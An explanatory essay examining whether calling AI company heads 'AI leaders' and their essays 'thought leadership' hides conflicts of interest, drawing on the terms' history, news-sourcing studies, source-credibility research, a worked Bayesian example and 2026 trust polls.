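# "AI leaders" and "thought leadership": do the words show a conflict between industry figures and AI safety advocacy?

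## What do "AI leader" and "thought leadership" mean, and what kind of conflict could they show?

Journalists often call the people who run artificial intelligence (AI) companies "AI leaders" and treat their essays as guidance on how dangerous the technology is. These people also sell the technology they warn about. The business term for this kind of publishing is "thought leadership", which means putting out ideas to gain recognition as an authority, often as part of a firm's marketing. People use both terms loosely, so whether the terms point to a conflict, and between whom, depends on what they are taken to mean.

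Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported in The New York Times on September 12 that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted a global slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, had agreed with him within hours. Someone who reads only the headline learns that prominent people in AI want to go slower, but has to read the first two paragraphs to learn the four men's jobs. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported, well down its account of the same day, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidential paperwork to go public. The two firms were therefore preparing to sell shares to investors while their chief executives asked the industry to slow down. That could make the warning more or less believable, and readers can't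 tell which from the word "leader".

### Who counts as an AI leader

Isaac used "AI leaders" for the chief executives and founders of AI firms, but other writers use it for different people. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) covered an appeal by scientists, policymakers and actors, including some AI pioneers, to stop work on AI that outperforms all humans until it is proven safe. These "leaders" were mostly people with a reputation, which a scientist can have without a company. Roose reported in The New York Times in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's best-known researchers, had left Google that year to speak more freely about possible harms. The same article uses the phrase "AI leaders' warnings" directly before a quotation from Altman, so the term covered both Hinton, who had left his job to speak, and Altman, who still held his.

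The phrase "AI leaders" can cover even more people. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI development. The signatories included Amodei but not Altman, and most of the others presumably lead projects at most. Inquirer's *AI leaders call for industry slowdown after security scare*, a report from the news agency AFP, applied the label to all of them.

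Business writers also say that a firm "leads" when it is ahead of its rivals in sales or technology, as in "leading AI companies". This sense is easily confused with the others. The head of a leading company becomes a leading voice, and then a leading voice on whether the company's product is safe. Being ahead in the market is decent evidence that someone can get a powerful model built, but weaker evidence that they judge the risks well. "Company head" is the plainer term, and it makes the person's tie to the company clear.

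### Where "thought leader" came from

Joel Kurtzman, the founding editor of the management magazine *strategy+business*, is usually credited with coining "thought leader". Kleiner (2016), in *Remembering Joel Kurtzman*, wrote that Kurtzman coined it in the magazine's first issue. Korn Ferry, the consultancy whose magazine Kurtzman later edited, repeated the claim in its tribute, *A Unique Leader at the Right Time* (2016). The usual date is 1994, when Kurtzman needed a name for a new interview slot, according to Kellaway (2007) in *Don't give 'thought leaders' a second thought*.

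Even the date is uncertain. In his own account, strategy+business' *Looking Back with Prescience*, Kurtzman says a partner at the consultancy Booz-Allen & Hamilton approached him in 1994 about starting a journal. He dates one of its early articles, on "intelligent agents", to October 1995. An old copy of Wikipedia's *Strategy+Business* lists that article in issue 1, along with an interview titled "Thought Leader: Charles Handy", so the first of the interviews probably appeared in 1995.

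The phrase is about a century older. Wiktionary quotes an 1887 biography that ranks the preacher Henry Ward Beecher among the "great thought leaders in America". Kyff (2016), in *Second Thoughts About Our Leaders*, thinks the term then went unused for about a hundred years and took off in the late 1990s. That timing fits the view that Kurtzman popularised it, but the term did appear in the interim. Garner, in *Garner's Usage Tip of the Day*, found it in a 1977 trade-press article about the chemical company Monsanto, which planned to aim magazine advertisements at "thought leaders", and in a 1987 Forbes column that mocked "supposed thought-leaders".

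As the article's title, "Monsanto Speaks Out on Benefit/Risk", suggests, Monsanto was already trying to shape opinion about the dangers of its own industry in 1977. It aimed its campaign at thought leaders, whereas when a newspaper treats a chief executive's essay as thought leadership today, the thought leader is someone inside the company.

Kurtzman's magazine falls somewhere between the two. He wrote that its target readers were mostly chief executives and heads of business units, "the same people who were clients of the firm". The firm, which owned the magazine, put its name on the cover only as a small logo in white ink so that the magazine could build its own identity. Kurtzman left in 1999 for the accounting and consulting firm PwC, where his title was "global lead partner for thought leadership and innovation".

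In 2007, Kellaway wrote about a "Thought Leader Index" for which a communications consultancy had asked chief executives, trade union leaders and editors to name their favourites. Google came top among companies and Apple second. Kellaway could not find the thought in either case and concluded, more or less as a joke, that the term was a new way of saying "successful". Her point bears on AI because people may call somebody a thought leader for being successful, without having any view on the quality of that person's ideas.

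### Drezner's thought leaders and their patrons

The best-known serious treatment of thought leadership is *The Ideas Industry* (2017) by Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, which contrasts thought leaders with public intellectuals. He defines a public intellectual as an expert who has enough training to comment on many public questions and works mainly as a critic. A thought leader, in contrast, is an "intellectual evangelist" who has one big idea, believes it will change the world and tries to convert everyone they can reach.

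In *Triumph of the Thought Leader* (The Chronicle of Higher Education, 2017), an essay adapted from the book, Drezner argues that a debate full of critics keeps new ideas out, while a debate full of evangelists never gets rid of bad ones. He complains that the balance has tipped towards the evangelists, and blames falling trust in authority, political polarisation and economic inequality. He thinks inequality matters most because it has produced rich patrons who want their money to have a direct effect on the world. These patrons would rather fund thought leaders, who propose changes and believe they can make a difference, than professors who explain why a plan will probably fail.

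Drezner argues that patrons give a larger platform to people who already hold ideas that please the rich, so nobody has to change their mind for money. He supports this more with examples, such as Peter Thiel paying young people to skip college, than with measurement, so it is best read as a plausible account of how money could select ideas. Eric Alterman went further in The Nation's *‘Thought Leaders’ and the Plutocrats Who Love Them*, claiming that the wealthy have taken over intellectual culture. A reply in Inside Higher Ed challenged the distinction itself, calling Drezner's usage idiosyncratic and arguing that a healthy intellectual is both creator and critic.

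AI company heads only partly fit Drezner's idea of a thought leader. Executives were already in the category in 2017. Pro Rhetoric's *What Is "Thought Leadership"?* quotes a New Republic review of Drezner's book that lists Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior executive at Facebook, as a typical thought leader. The AI case goes beyond Drezner's, because he describes the thinker and the patron as two people, whereas a company head who publishes an essay is both. But Amodei's September essay fits poorly in another way. It has the big theme and the proposals, but he also reverses himself in it, which an evangelist with one idea does not usually do. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* noted that he said slowing down had not made much sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak to do serious damage on their own.

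### Who else is in the argument

Company heads are one of several groups in the debate about AI risk. Safety staff at the same firms work to keep the systems under control, and some resign in protest, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did three days before Amodei's essay. Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and failures. Amodei and Altman have now promised some of them access like an employee's, which would make them embedded evaluators. Campaign groups do AI safety advocacy, which is organised work to reduce the risks through law, public pressure or industry practice. The founder of one such group, the watchdog Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the agreement among the July petitioners was a warning to take seriously. Funders, including foundations, rich individuals and the AI companies, pay for research and campaigning. Critics focused on present harms object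 that other dangers get too little attention, and *Brainrot* (2026) argues that addiction and the loss of human skills are among those neglected dangers.

### Conflict of interest, agenda-setting and capture

The most careful definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report, defines it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary interest. The primary interest is what the judgement ought to serve, such as a patient's welfare. The secondary interest may be money, but it may also be promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend.

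A conflict of interest requires only a risk that someone's judgment will be swayed, whether or not it is, so identifying one is a judgment about the person's situation, not their character. Doctors often say they would never let money sway them, but the chapter argues that outsiders have no reliable way to check. Motives are hard to establish, inquiries into them are intrusive, and the people who depend on the advice often cannot tell whether it was good until the harm has happened. The chapter adds that some institutions avoid the phrase "conflict of interest" and write "relationships with industry" instead, which obscures how serious the risk is.

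Applying the idea of a conflict of interest to AI takes some care, because a chief executive has duties to his company but no agreed duty to the public like a doctor's duty to a patient. When he praises his product to a customer, nobody calls it a conflict of interest, because the customer knows he is selling and discounts what he says. The concept starts to apply when he speaks as an adviser to the public on whether the technology endangers them, since his judgement should then serve their safety. The label could affect how people hear him, because "AI leader" suggests an adviser, while "company head" reminds them that he has something to sell.

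Agenda-setting is influence over which questions get attention, rather than over the answers. The term comes from research on election news, which compared the issues that newspapers stressed with the issues that voters called important. The idea also applies to policy. *Brainrot* cites the political scientist Deborah Stone for the view that defining a problem is already a political act, since it affects what officials attend to. In research, Drezner argued that professors' political preferences need not spoil their work but "do bias the questions they ask". The worry about AI companies is that their funding could have the same effect. Every paper they pay for could be sound, and the papers as a whole could still lean towards the questions that suit the companies.

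Regulatory capture is a stronger charge. Scholars now commonly use the definition from Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), and The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes it in full. Under this definition, regulation must consistently or repeatedly turn away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A single lenient rule would not meet that test, and neither would a rule that suited the industry by accident.

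Moss and Carpenter add that capture comes in degrees. It is weak when the rules serve the public less well than they could but still do more good than harm, and strong when the public would be better off without them. Carpenter concedes in ProMarket that the "public interest" is hard to define and that scholars have not settled on the warning signs that would identify a captured regulator. In AI, capture is most likely to happen through expertise. Officials who know they do not understand the technology ask those who do, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant firms that supply the answers have their own interests at stake.

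### Two meanings of "conflict"

"Conflict" can mean a conflict of interest within one speaker or opposition between two groups who want different things. People arguing about AI leaders often confuse the two, as if showing that Amodei has a financial stake also showed that he opposes the safety campaigners.

It does not. When Amodei and his own company's researchers signed the same petition in July 2026, he had a large stake in Anthropic's success and they were all asking for the same thing. That is a conflict of interest with no opposition, at least on the point in the petition. For the reverse case, imagine two university researchers with no money from any AI company. One wants a legislature to spend its only hearing of the year on the risk of human extinction, and the other wants it spent on chatbot addiction. They are opponents, and neither has a financial stake in the industry. (Each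 may want recognition, which also counts as a secondary interest, so perhaps nobody in public debate is entirely free of one.)

### What the label might show

Nobody seems to have studied the label "AI leader" itself, so any answer has to come from related evidence about whom reporters quote, whom audiences believe, what companies gain by warning about AI, and who funds research. That evidence can be compared with three readings of the label.

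One possible conflict is that the label hides a financial stake. The closest parallel is the medical chapter's remark about "relationships with industry", a respectable phrase used where readers should be warned about money. This explanation holds only if the label leaves out the money, readers overlook it, and they would judge a leader's warning about AI differently once somebody pointed it out.

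Another possible reading is that the label only describes who has power, which is roughly Kellaway's view of "thought leader". The heads of the largest AI companies can slow the technology down by deciding to, which no campaign group can do. On this reading, a reporter who calls them leaders is stating a fact. Any mistake is made by readers who assume that people with power over the companies are also authorities on the risk.

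The third reading is that "AI leaders" is a habit of headline writing and shows nothing. The September coverage gives this some support. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported the same events for Axios without using the phrase in the headline. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* had "boss" in the headline and "AI leaders" in the line below it. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* had "AI experts" underneath, and the story included quotes from safety researchers as well as executives. "Leaders" is also practical because it is short and covers everybody, including Hassabis, who is a chair and not a chief executive. If editors pick among these words by length and convenience, the choice reveals nothing about what they think of the industry. It could still affect readers, who see "boss" on one page and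 "expert" on another and do not know that the choice was arbitrary.

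## Who gets quoted as an expert or leader on AI?

Reporters choose whom to quote before editors choose whether to call that person a "leader", "boss" or "expert". Several researchers have counted whom reporters quote. People from technology companies come first or joint first in most of the counts, but the size of their lead depends heavily on what the researchers counted and how they classified professors who also work for a company.

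### What the counts found

Much of the later research builds on *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), which analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. The Reuters Institute's announcement of the results, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, reported that nearly 60% of the articles were about new products and other industry news. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers, and 12% of the articles mentioned Musk. The study came out four years before ChatGPT, when AI news included stories about products such as running shoes, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

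The study's best-known figure is 33%, which the institute has described in two ways. In the announcement, it was the share of articles based on industry sources. In the Reuters Institute's 2019 follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, it was the industry's share of all the different sources, with academics at 17%. The second description is probably right, since Nielsen, one of the original researchers, used it again in a later overview, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

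The figures for The New York Times are much higher. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) sampled the newspaper's articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Of the people mentioned, 61% worked in commercial technology and only 3.5% came from civil society organisations, which would normally include safety campaign groups. Barakat works for The Maybe, a firm that studies the politics of technology, and she doesn't give the number of articles behind the percentages. Her sample also included a story about a lawsuit by Musk's company X against a research group. Reporters will include company people in a story like that because the company is part of the news, whether or not they consider those people experts.

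The industry's lead looks smaller in a more recent and more detailed count. In *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026) collected 905 articles about text-generating AI, published in ten German newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024. They used software to find the names, then sorted the speakers by hand. Of 1,247 speakers, 30.07% came from for-profit organisations and 29.83% from science. About 12% were politicians.

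The tie between the for-profit group and science disappeared when Lüders and colleagues reclassified scientists whose research depended on an organisation with its own interests, such as a company laboratory. Counting these scientists in the for-profit group raised its share to 34.4% and lowered that of science to 25.5%. They warn that some of these scientists may have depended on organisations other than companies. The for-profit group is also broader than the AI industry. From July to September 2023, about half of the business people in it spoke as users of the technology or as people affected by it, so the group can include a manager who tries out ChatGPT at work as well as Altman. The sample leaves out two of Germany's most influential dailies.

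French coverage looks closer to British coverage. Tsimpoukis, in *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, mapped the people and organisations that nine national newspapers named in 13,795 articles between 2012 and mid-2022. Large technology companies and government dominated the map for 2016 to 2019, along with carmakers and the defence industry. More critical coverage grew later, much of it about facial recognition, and mostly in left and centre-left papers. Newspapers can name people without quoting them, though, so the map doesn't show who was quoted.

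The best available figures on individual executives come from Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), which covers 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 outlets in 37 markets. Carma sells media monitoring and analysis, so the study also advertises its services. Altman received 33% of the coverage of "AI leaders", Musk 27%, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia 13%, Zuckerberg of Meta 9%, Satya Nadella of Microsoft 5% and Amodei 4%. These are shares of the coverage of leaders, so Altman did not necessarily appear in a third of all the articles.

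All six of the leaders Carma names run companies. Carma uses the loose label "AI leaders" as a category, and its published ranking leaves out the scientists whom newspapers also call AI leaders. Musk and Altman were also the most visible individuals in the German study, which counted everybody, but together they accounted for only about 5% of the 1,247 speakers, and most people in the sample appeared just once.

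### "Experts" and "outside experts"

Barakat also looked at how The New York Times described its sources. The newspaper called people from technology companies "AI experts" and often quoted them to explain what a system could do. It tended to present academics and campaigners as sceptics, whatever they had said. It called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". Barakat argues that, because nobody writes "inside expert", the word "outside" implies that expertise is normally found inside the company.

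This is a good observation, but she supports it with examples and doesn't count how often each phrase occurred. "Outside expert" can also be a compliment, because reporters use it for someone who had no part in the work under discussion and can therefore judge it freely. In one of her examples, "tech leaders" exploit anti-China feeling in Washington while "civil society groups and academics" warn of the consequences. The groups and academics come across badly because they are unnamed, but the reporter also criticises the tech leaders, even while calling them "leaders".

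The German researchers tried to classify speakers' expertise separately from their employment. They distinguished people who can build AI systems from people who study how the systems work and people who assess the effects on society, such as lawyers and ethicists. Among the 730 speakers with some claim to expertise, builders made up about 41%, assessors 25% and those who study the systems 20%. About four in five builders had ties to AI or software companies. Lüders and colleagues conclude that independent accounts of how the technology works were scarce. They treat the result as tentative because two coders did not agree closely enough on which kind of expert each speaker was.

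One of the study's examples shows how hard it is to classify experts without looking at their employer. A Berlin newspaper had quoted Altman's remark that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited". The coders classified him as an expert in developing language models because he belonged to OpenAI. They add that the same remark from someone in the arts would probably have gone under "other". Newspapers may well also treat a statement as expert because of where the speaker works.

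A professor quoted in the news may also have industry ties. For its 2019 follow-up, the Reuters Institute searched 114 major news outlets, going back to 1980, for the names of the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. The 16% who had industry ties received 64.8% of the news mentions but 18.3% of the academic citations. The ten most-mentioned academics in each country received at least 70% of the mentions, and more than half of the 300 had none. In the researchers' statistical model, an industry tie predicted how often the news mentioned an academic, but academic citations did not. It is unclear whether industry ties led to news coverage or the reverse, because companies such as DeepMind were hiring well-known academics, and some of the 16% may have been famous before they had industry ties.

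Canadian newspapers also kept returning to a few scientists. For *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) studied coverage from 2012 to 2021 and interviewed journalists. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the technique behind today's AI and the founder of a research institute in Montreal, appeared in 344 articles. The most-cited critic of AI was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions. The three researchers describe the computer scientists as spokespeople for a network of laboratories, companies and public funders that all wanted AI to succeed. On this view, a scientist who owns no shares in a technology can still have a stake in it, because a career and a laboratory's budget may depend on its success.

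The Canadian study criticised Bengio and Hinton for promoting AI, but they now say something very different. A commentary in The Logic, a Canadian business publication, complains that the sector's most prominent leaders use their position almost solely to preach AI's existential dangers, and that this drowns out other work and slows the use of AI. Both complaints are about how much of the debate a few famous people take up, rather than their expertise, which nobody denies. That problem seems to have continued even though their message has changed completely.

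Open letters can make the circle of recognised experts smaller still. In a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which the AI Now Institute excerpted, the institute's director, Amba Kak, said that letters by technology-industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". A letter with famous signatures makes a story by itself, and the signatories are then the obvious people to call. Researchers who work on discrimination or labour conditions have to argue their way into a discussion that somebody else has already defined. (The editorial also argues that talk of extinction crowds out present harms, which is a separate claim.)

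The German figures partly support Kak. Coverage peaked in spring 2023, around the time of the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In April, builders made up 35% of speakers and assessors 18%, and both groups overtook the ordinary users who had dominated until then. Builders gained the most, but lawyers, ethicists and social scientists were heard too, and they were the largest group of experts from July to September. Lüders and colleagues say only that the letter may have caused the April shift. If it did, it brought some new people into the discussion along with the usual ones.

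### How company heads get into the news

Much of this can be explained without favouritism. Reporters need an occasion to write a story, and companies provide occasions all year by launching products, holding conferences and raising money. Carma found that positive coverage in 2025 jumped at such moments and faded in between. When a company announces a model, a reporter will quote someone from the company. A campaign group that has been saying the same thing for months has a harder time getting quoted, even if it is right.

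Time pressure adds to this. Journalists told the Reuters Institute that they go back to people who speak well and answer quickly, because finding a new source takes time and may yield nothing usable. One estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. Some said they regularly wrote stories from press releases, though others strongly denied it, and some admitted to reusing quotations from other outlets' articles. Reusing quotations can turn a single interview into many appearances, which is one way a person can become the usual voice on a subject without anyone deciding that they should.

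Executives can also publish an essay or go on a podcast instead of giving a press interview. Amodei came last among Carma's six leaders in 2025, but his September 2026 essay was international news within hours. An essay lets him choose the subject, the order of the arguments and the length, and the reporters who cover it start from his version of the problem. This is both agenda-setting and thought leadership, as the previous section defines them. It can work even when the coverage is sceptical, because the articles still discuss the subject he chose, a slowdown.

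There are now enough of these texts for scholars to study them as a genre. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) analyses writing about technology's effects on society by what it calls the "AI executive elite". This group is drawn from the chief executives and technology chiefs of Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, and the heads of large venture capital firms that have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. The paper excludes chief scientists and academics because it studies the ideas of people with direct power over money and development. That makes it useful for understanding executives, but not for comparing how they and the scientists they employ write about AI.

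Magazine lists give people another title to be introduced with. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) reports that top executives made up 33% of TIME's list of the 100 most influential people in AI, compared with 13% of a United Nations advisory body and none of a working party of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. TIME set out to list influential people, and executives do have a lot of influence. But the study used TIME's list as its sample of "AI influencers", whose hopes and fears it compared with those of the American public, partly because the list covered more sectors than the two official ones. The sample still depends on a magazine's judgement about who matters, and a later reporter could cite the result as what influential people in AI believe.

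Politicians call on many of the same people. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) lists the witnesses at the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. Altman and an IBM executive testified at the first hearing, Amodei at the second, and the president of Microsoft at the third, alongside academics. The sixth hearing was about insiders' perspectives, and its witnesses included William Saunders, who had left the industry. Reporters cover hearings, so company heads who testify also get quoted more.

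### The case for quoting them

A Canadian journalist defended quoting industry figures, telling Dandurand and colleagues that nobody is better placed to talk about AI than the people who build it. For some questions this is plainly right. Only OpenAI's management can say when OpenAI intends to release a model, for example. And if four people could slow down much of the industry, readers need to know what those four intend, so a story about a slowdown should include them.

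The defence of quoting company heads gets weaker as the question moves away from the company. Engineers know how their system behaved in testing, but an outside evaluator with enough access could check what they say. Running the company gives nobody special authority on whether society should accept the risk. Yet one interview often covers all of these questions, and a company head's authority on the release date carries over to the risk.

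AI coverage does seem to give business people an unusual amount of space. Lüders and colleagues note that scientists are usually the largest group in news about stem cells, infectious diseases or genome sequencing. They suggest that business becomes more central once a technology is expected to make or lose money, as in coverage of carbon capture. The emphasis on business in AI coverage could be bias or an accurate reflection of where AI is made, and counting speakers can't settle which. No study has established what the right share would be, and quoting each sector equally would not obviously inform readers better.

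Reporters also quote people to contradict them, and an article that disputes Altman's claims counts towards his share of coverage just as a flattering profile does. Studies of tone do not find that industry voices make all coverage friendly. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises research on newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023, which found the reporting more critical than earlier work had assumed. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news leans towards cautionary stories about AI, as it does on other subjects. Earlier research mostly suggests that coverage favours the industry. Nielsen's overview describes coverage that is led by industry and often takes its claims at face value, but notes that many technologists complain of relentless negativity.

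It may matter more whether a company's people are the only ones quoted. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) studied three prominent American dailies and found a generally cautious tone, which was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Quoting someone else as well might make a story more cautious. Reporters may also use a single source mainly for short product stories, which would have been positive anyway.

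None of these counts has a separate category for AI safety advocates. Researchers sort speakers by employer, so they count a campaigner as "civil society" and a professor who campaigns as a scientist. The figures therefore show that company people get a lot of space, but not how much of it safety advocates would otherwise have had. They also don't measure whether readers believe what they read, which would require polls.

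### One headline, written three ways

The headline on Isaac's report in The New York Times of September 12, 2026, shows what the choice of label does in practice. Here it is in a slightly shortened form, followed by two rewrites:

- AI leaders call for slowing down AI development
- Heads of AI companies call for slowing down AI development
- Executives whose firms plan to list on the stock market call for slowing down AI development

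A reader of the first version learns that the speakers are important, but not what their jobs are or what financial stake they have.

The second version is two words longer and gives their jobs. Readers can infer that these people earn their living from the technology they want to slow down, which is a reason to doubt them. Their jobs also give readers a reason to take them seriously and make the news more important, because they could act on the call.

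The third version, which names a particular financial interest, is the worst of the three. It omits the fact that the executives make AI. It is also wrong about some of them, because the reported filings were by Anthropic and OpenAI, while Hassabis works for Google, whose parent company has been on the stock market for years. And it implies a motive but leaves its effect unclear, since investors might like a cautious company or might want it to grow as fast as possible. The filings need their own sentence naming the two companies, which would fit well in the second paragraph.

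## Does being called a leader make people believe the warning?

A newspaper can publish a company head's warning and call him a leader, but its readers decide whether to believe him. Psychologists split that decision into judgements of competence (whether the speaker is in a position to know the truth) and trustworthiness (whether he would tell it). The word "leader" suggests competence but doesn't help readers judge his honesty, and company heads do badly in polls about honesty.

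### Competence and trustworthiness

Yale psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published the classic experiment in 1951. They had students read articles on disputed questions, such as whether anyone could build an atomic submarine. Some students saw a respected name on an article, and others saw a suspect one on the same text. For the submarine article, the names were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Across all topics, a net 23% or so of readers moved towards the article's position when they saw the respected name, compared with about 7% when they saw the suspect one. Both groups remembered the facts about equally well, so the sceptical readers had taken in the argument and rejected it.

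Four weeks later the gap had closed. Students who had seen the suspect name now agreed with the article more, and the others agreed with it less, apparently because they remembered the claim better than its source. Later researchers found this delayed effect only under certain conditions. If it happens with AI, a reader who dismisses Altman's warning in September may partly believe it by October, and the amount of coverage would matter more than the label.

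American students presumably considered *Pravda* neither knowledgeable nor trustworthy, so the experiment can't show which judgement mattered more. Hovland separated the two in a 1953 book with Irving Janis and Harold Kelley. In ordinary life, people often judge a source well on one and badly on the other. A homeowner may accept that a builder who has inspected the roof knows more about it, but still wonder whether it needs replacing, because the builder would get the job.

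In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested how persuasive a speaker is when he argues against his own interest. People read an interview with either a criminal or a prosecutor, who argued that the courts should have either more power or less. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts, but when he argued for stronger ones, which could only hurt him, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor.

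Readers can make that allowance only if they know the speaker's interest. The label "AI leader" leaves out the speaker's company, so it can remove a reason to believe a call for a slowdown as well as a reason to doubt it.

### How much a warning counts as evidence

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and a company head then warns that it is. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance the company head would give this warning if the danger were real. How much the warning should change the reader's estimate then depends on how likely the company head would be to say the same thing if there were no serious danger.

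A cynical reader thinks that warnings help sell the product by making it sound powerful, and so assumes a 60% chance that a leader would warn even if AI were not dangerous. Out of 100 such situations, AI is dangerous in 20, and the leader warns in 16 of those. The leader also warns in 48 of the 80 where AI is not dangerous. Of the 64 warnings, 16 are right, so hearing one raises the reader's belief that AI is dangerous only from 20% to 25%.

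A more charitable reader thinks the company head would lose customers and attract regulators by raising a false alarm, and so puts the chance that he warns in a safe situation at 0.1. He still warns in 16 of the 20 dangerous situations, but in only 8 of the 80 safe ones. Now 16 of the 24 warnings are right, and belief rises to 67%. Belief after the warning is (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × *f*), where *f* is the chance that he warns in a safe situation.

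| Chance that he would warn with no serious danger | Belief in the danger after he warns |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (he warns whatever the facts are) | 20% |
| 0.6 (warnings sell) | 25% |
| 0.35 (the reader can't decide between 0.6 and 0.1) | 36% |
| 0.1 (a false alarm would cost him) | 67% |

The two readers started with the same belief about AI, read the same sentence, and agree about what the speaker would do if the danger were real. They disagree only about his motives, and therefore about how much his warning counts as evidence. Whether companies gain by warning of danger is a factual question, and there is evidence on both sides.

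The fact that a company head profits from a warning is not evidence that the warning is false. In the first row of the table, the warning is worthless as evidence, and the reader's belief stays at 20%. It would fall below 20% only if the company head were more likely to warn when there was nothing to fear than when there was. Showing that a warning is good for business is a reason to ignore it and look for other evidence.

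The undecided reader in the third row ends up closer to the cynic than to the charitable reader, because someone who warns for commercial reasons warns more often, so a warning also makes the cynical view of the speaker more likely. After the warning, the undecided reader should raise the chance that the cynic is right about the speaker from 50% to 73%.

A warning's value as evidence also depends on the speaker's competence. An honest speaker who can't tell whether AI is dangerous is as likely to warn when it's safe as when it isn't, so his warning is no better evidence than a salesman's. A title that exaggerates someone's knowledge can therefore mislead readers even when he has nothing to sell.

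A headline that groups the warnings under "AI leaders" hides how much they depend on one another. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with Amodei within hours in September 2026. If the four warnings were independent, even the cynical reader's belief should rise from 20% to 44%. But if the four men share a commercial motive, or three of them are following the first, the later warnings add much less, and the cynic's belief should stay close to 25%, its level after one warning.

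Few readers do calculations like these, and a warning usually comes with reasons. If a company head publishes test results that outsiders can reproduce, his motives matter much less, because readers don't have to take his word for it.

### How far people trust company heads

Polls in 2026 suggest that most Americans are closer to the cynical reader. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released on September 30, found that 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% answered "not so much", 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot. The survey sampled 1,202 people, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

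In a survey published in August, the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked young Americans "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" and listed nine executives by name (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). A majority answered "don't trust" for each of the nine. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names* has the fuller list. Alex Karp of the data company Palantir was the most distrusted, at 81%, followed by Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, at 79%. About 76% distrusted Amodei and 74% distrusted Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Zuckerberg, Musk, Altman and Huang were all at around 70%, and Nadella was the least distrusted, at 65%.

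All 1,088 people in that survey were between 18 and 34. Lahiri's *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) omits this and gives the results right after figures for Americans in general, so a reader could easily mistake them for the view of the whole country. Young adults are gloomy on this subject. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on an annual survey with Bentley University, found that the share of 18-to-29-year-olds with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026.

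Amodei's result doesn't fit well with the idea that warnings earn trust. His company presents itself as unusually careful about safety, yet more young people distrusted him than distrusted Altman or Musk. Some of them may not have known who he was. Nadella's 35% for trust and 65% for distrust add up to 100, so the published figures seem to have no category for people who had never heard of him. Amodei was much less prominent than Altman in Carma's count of 2025 coverage, but so was Nadella, who did best in the survey, so obscurity can't be the whole explanation. CNBC also published the survey a month before Amodei's essay, and the essay may have changed some minds.

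People may also distrust company heads because they distrust companies. For its *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), Bentley University asked with Gallup, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" The question covers a bank with a chatbot as well as OpenAI. Among all adults, 27% answered "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024. That is close to the 24% who trusted the leaders of AI companies in the Quinnipiac University Poll. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it would be consistent with the public trusting the heads of AI companies about as much as it trusts other businesses.

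These polls measure whether people trust AI executives to act well, not whether people believe the executives' warnings. CNBC's question was about acting responsibly, and Johnson (2026) wrote in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions "in society's best interests". Somebody could think that Altman will always put his company first and also that he is right about the risk. Belief could even cause the distrust, since people who believe an executive when he calls his product a threat to humanity have a good reason not to trust him if he keeps building it.

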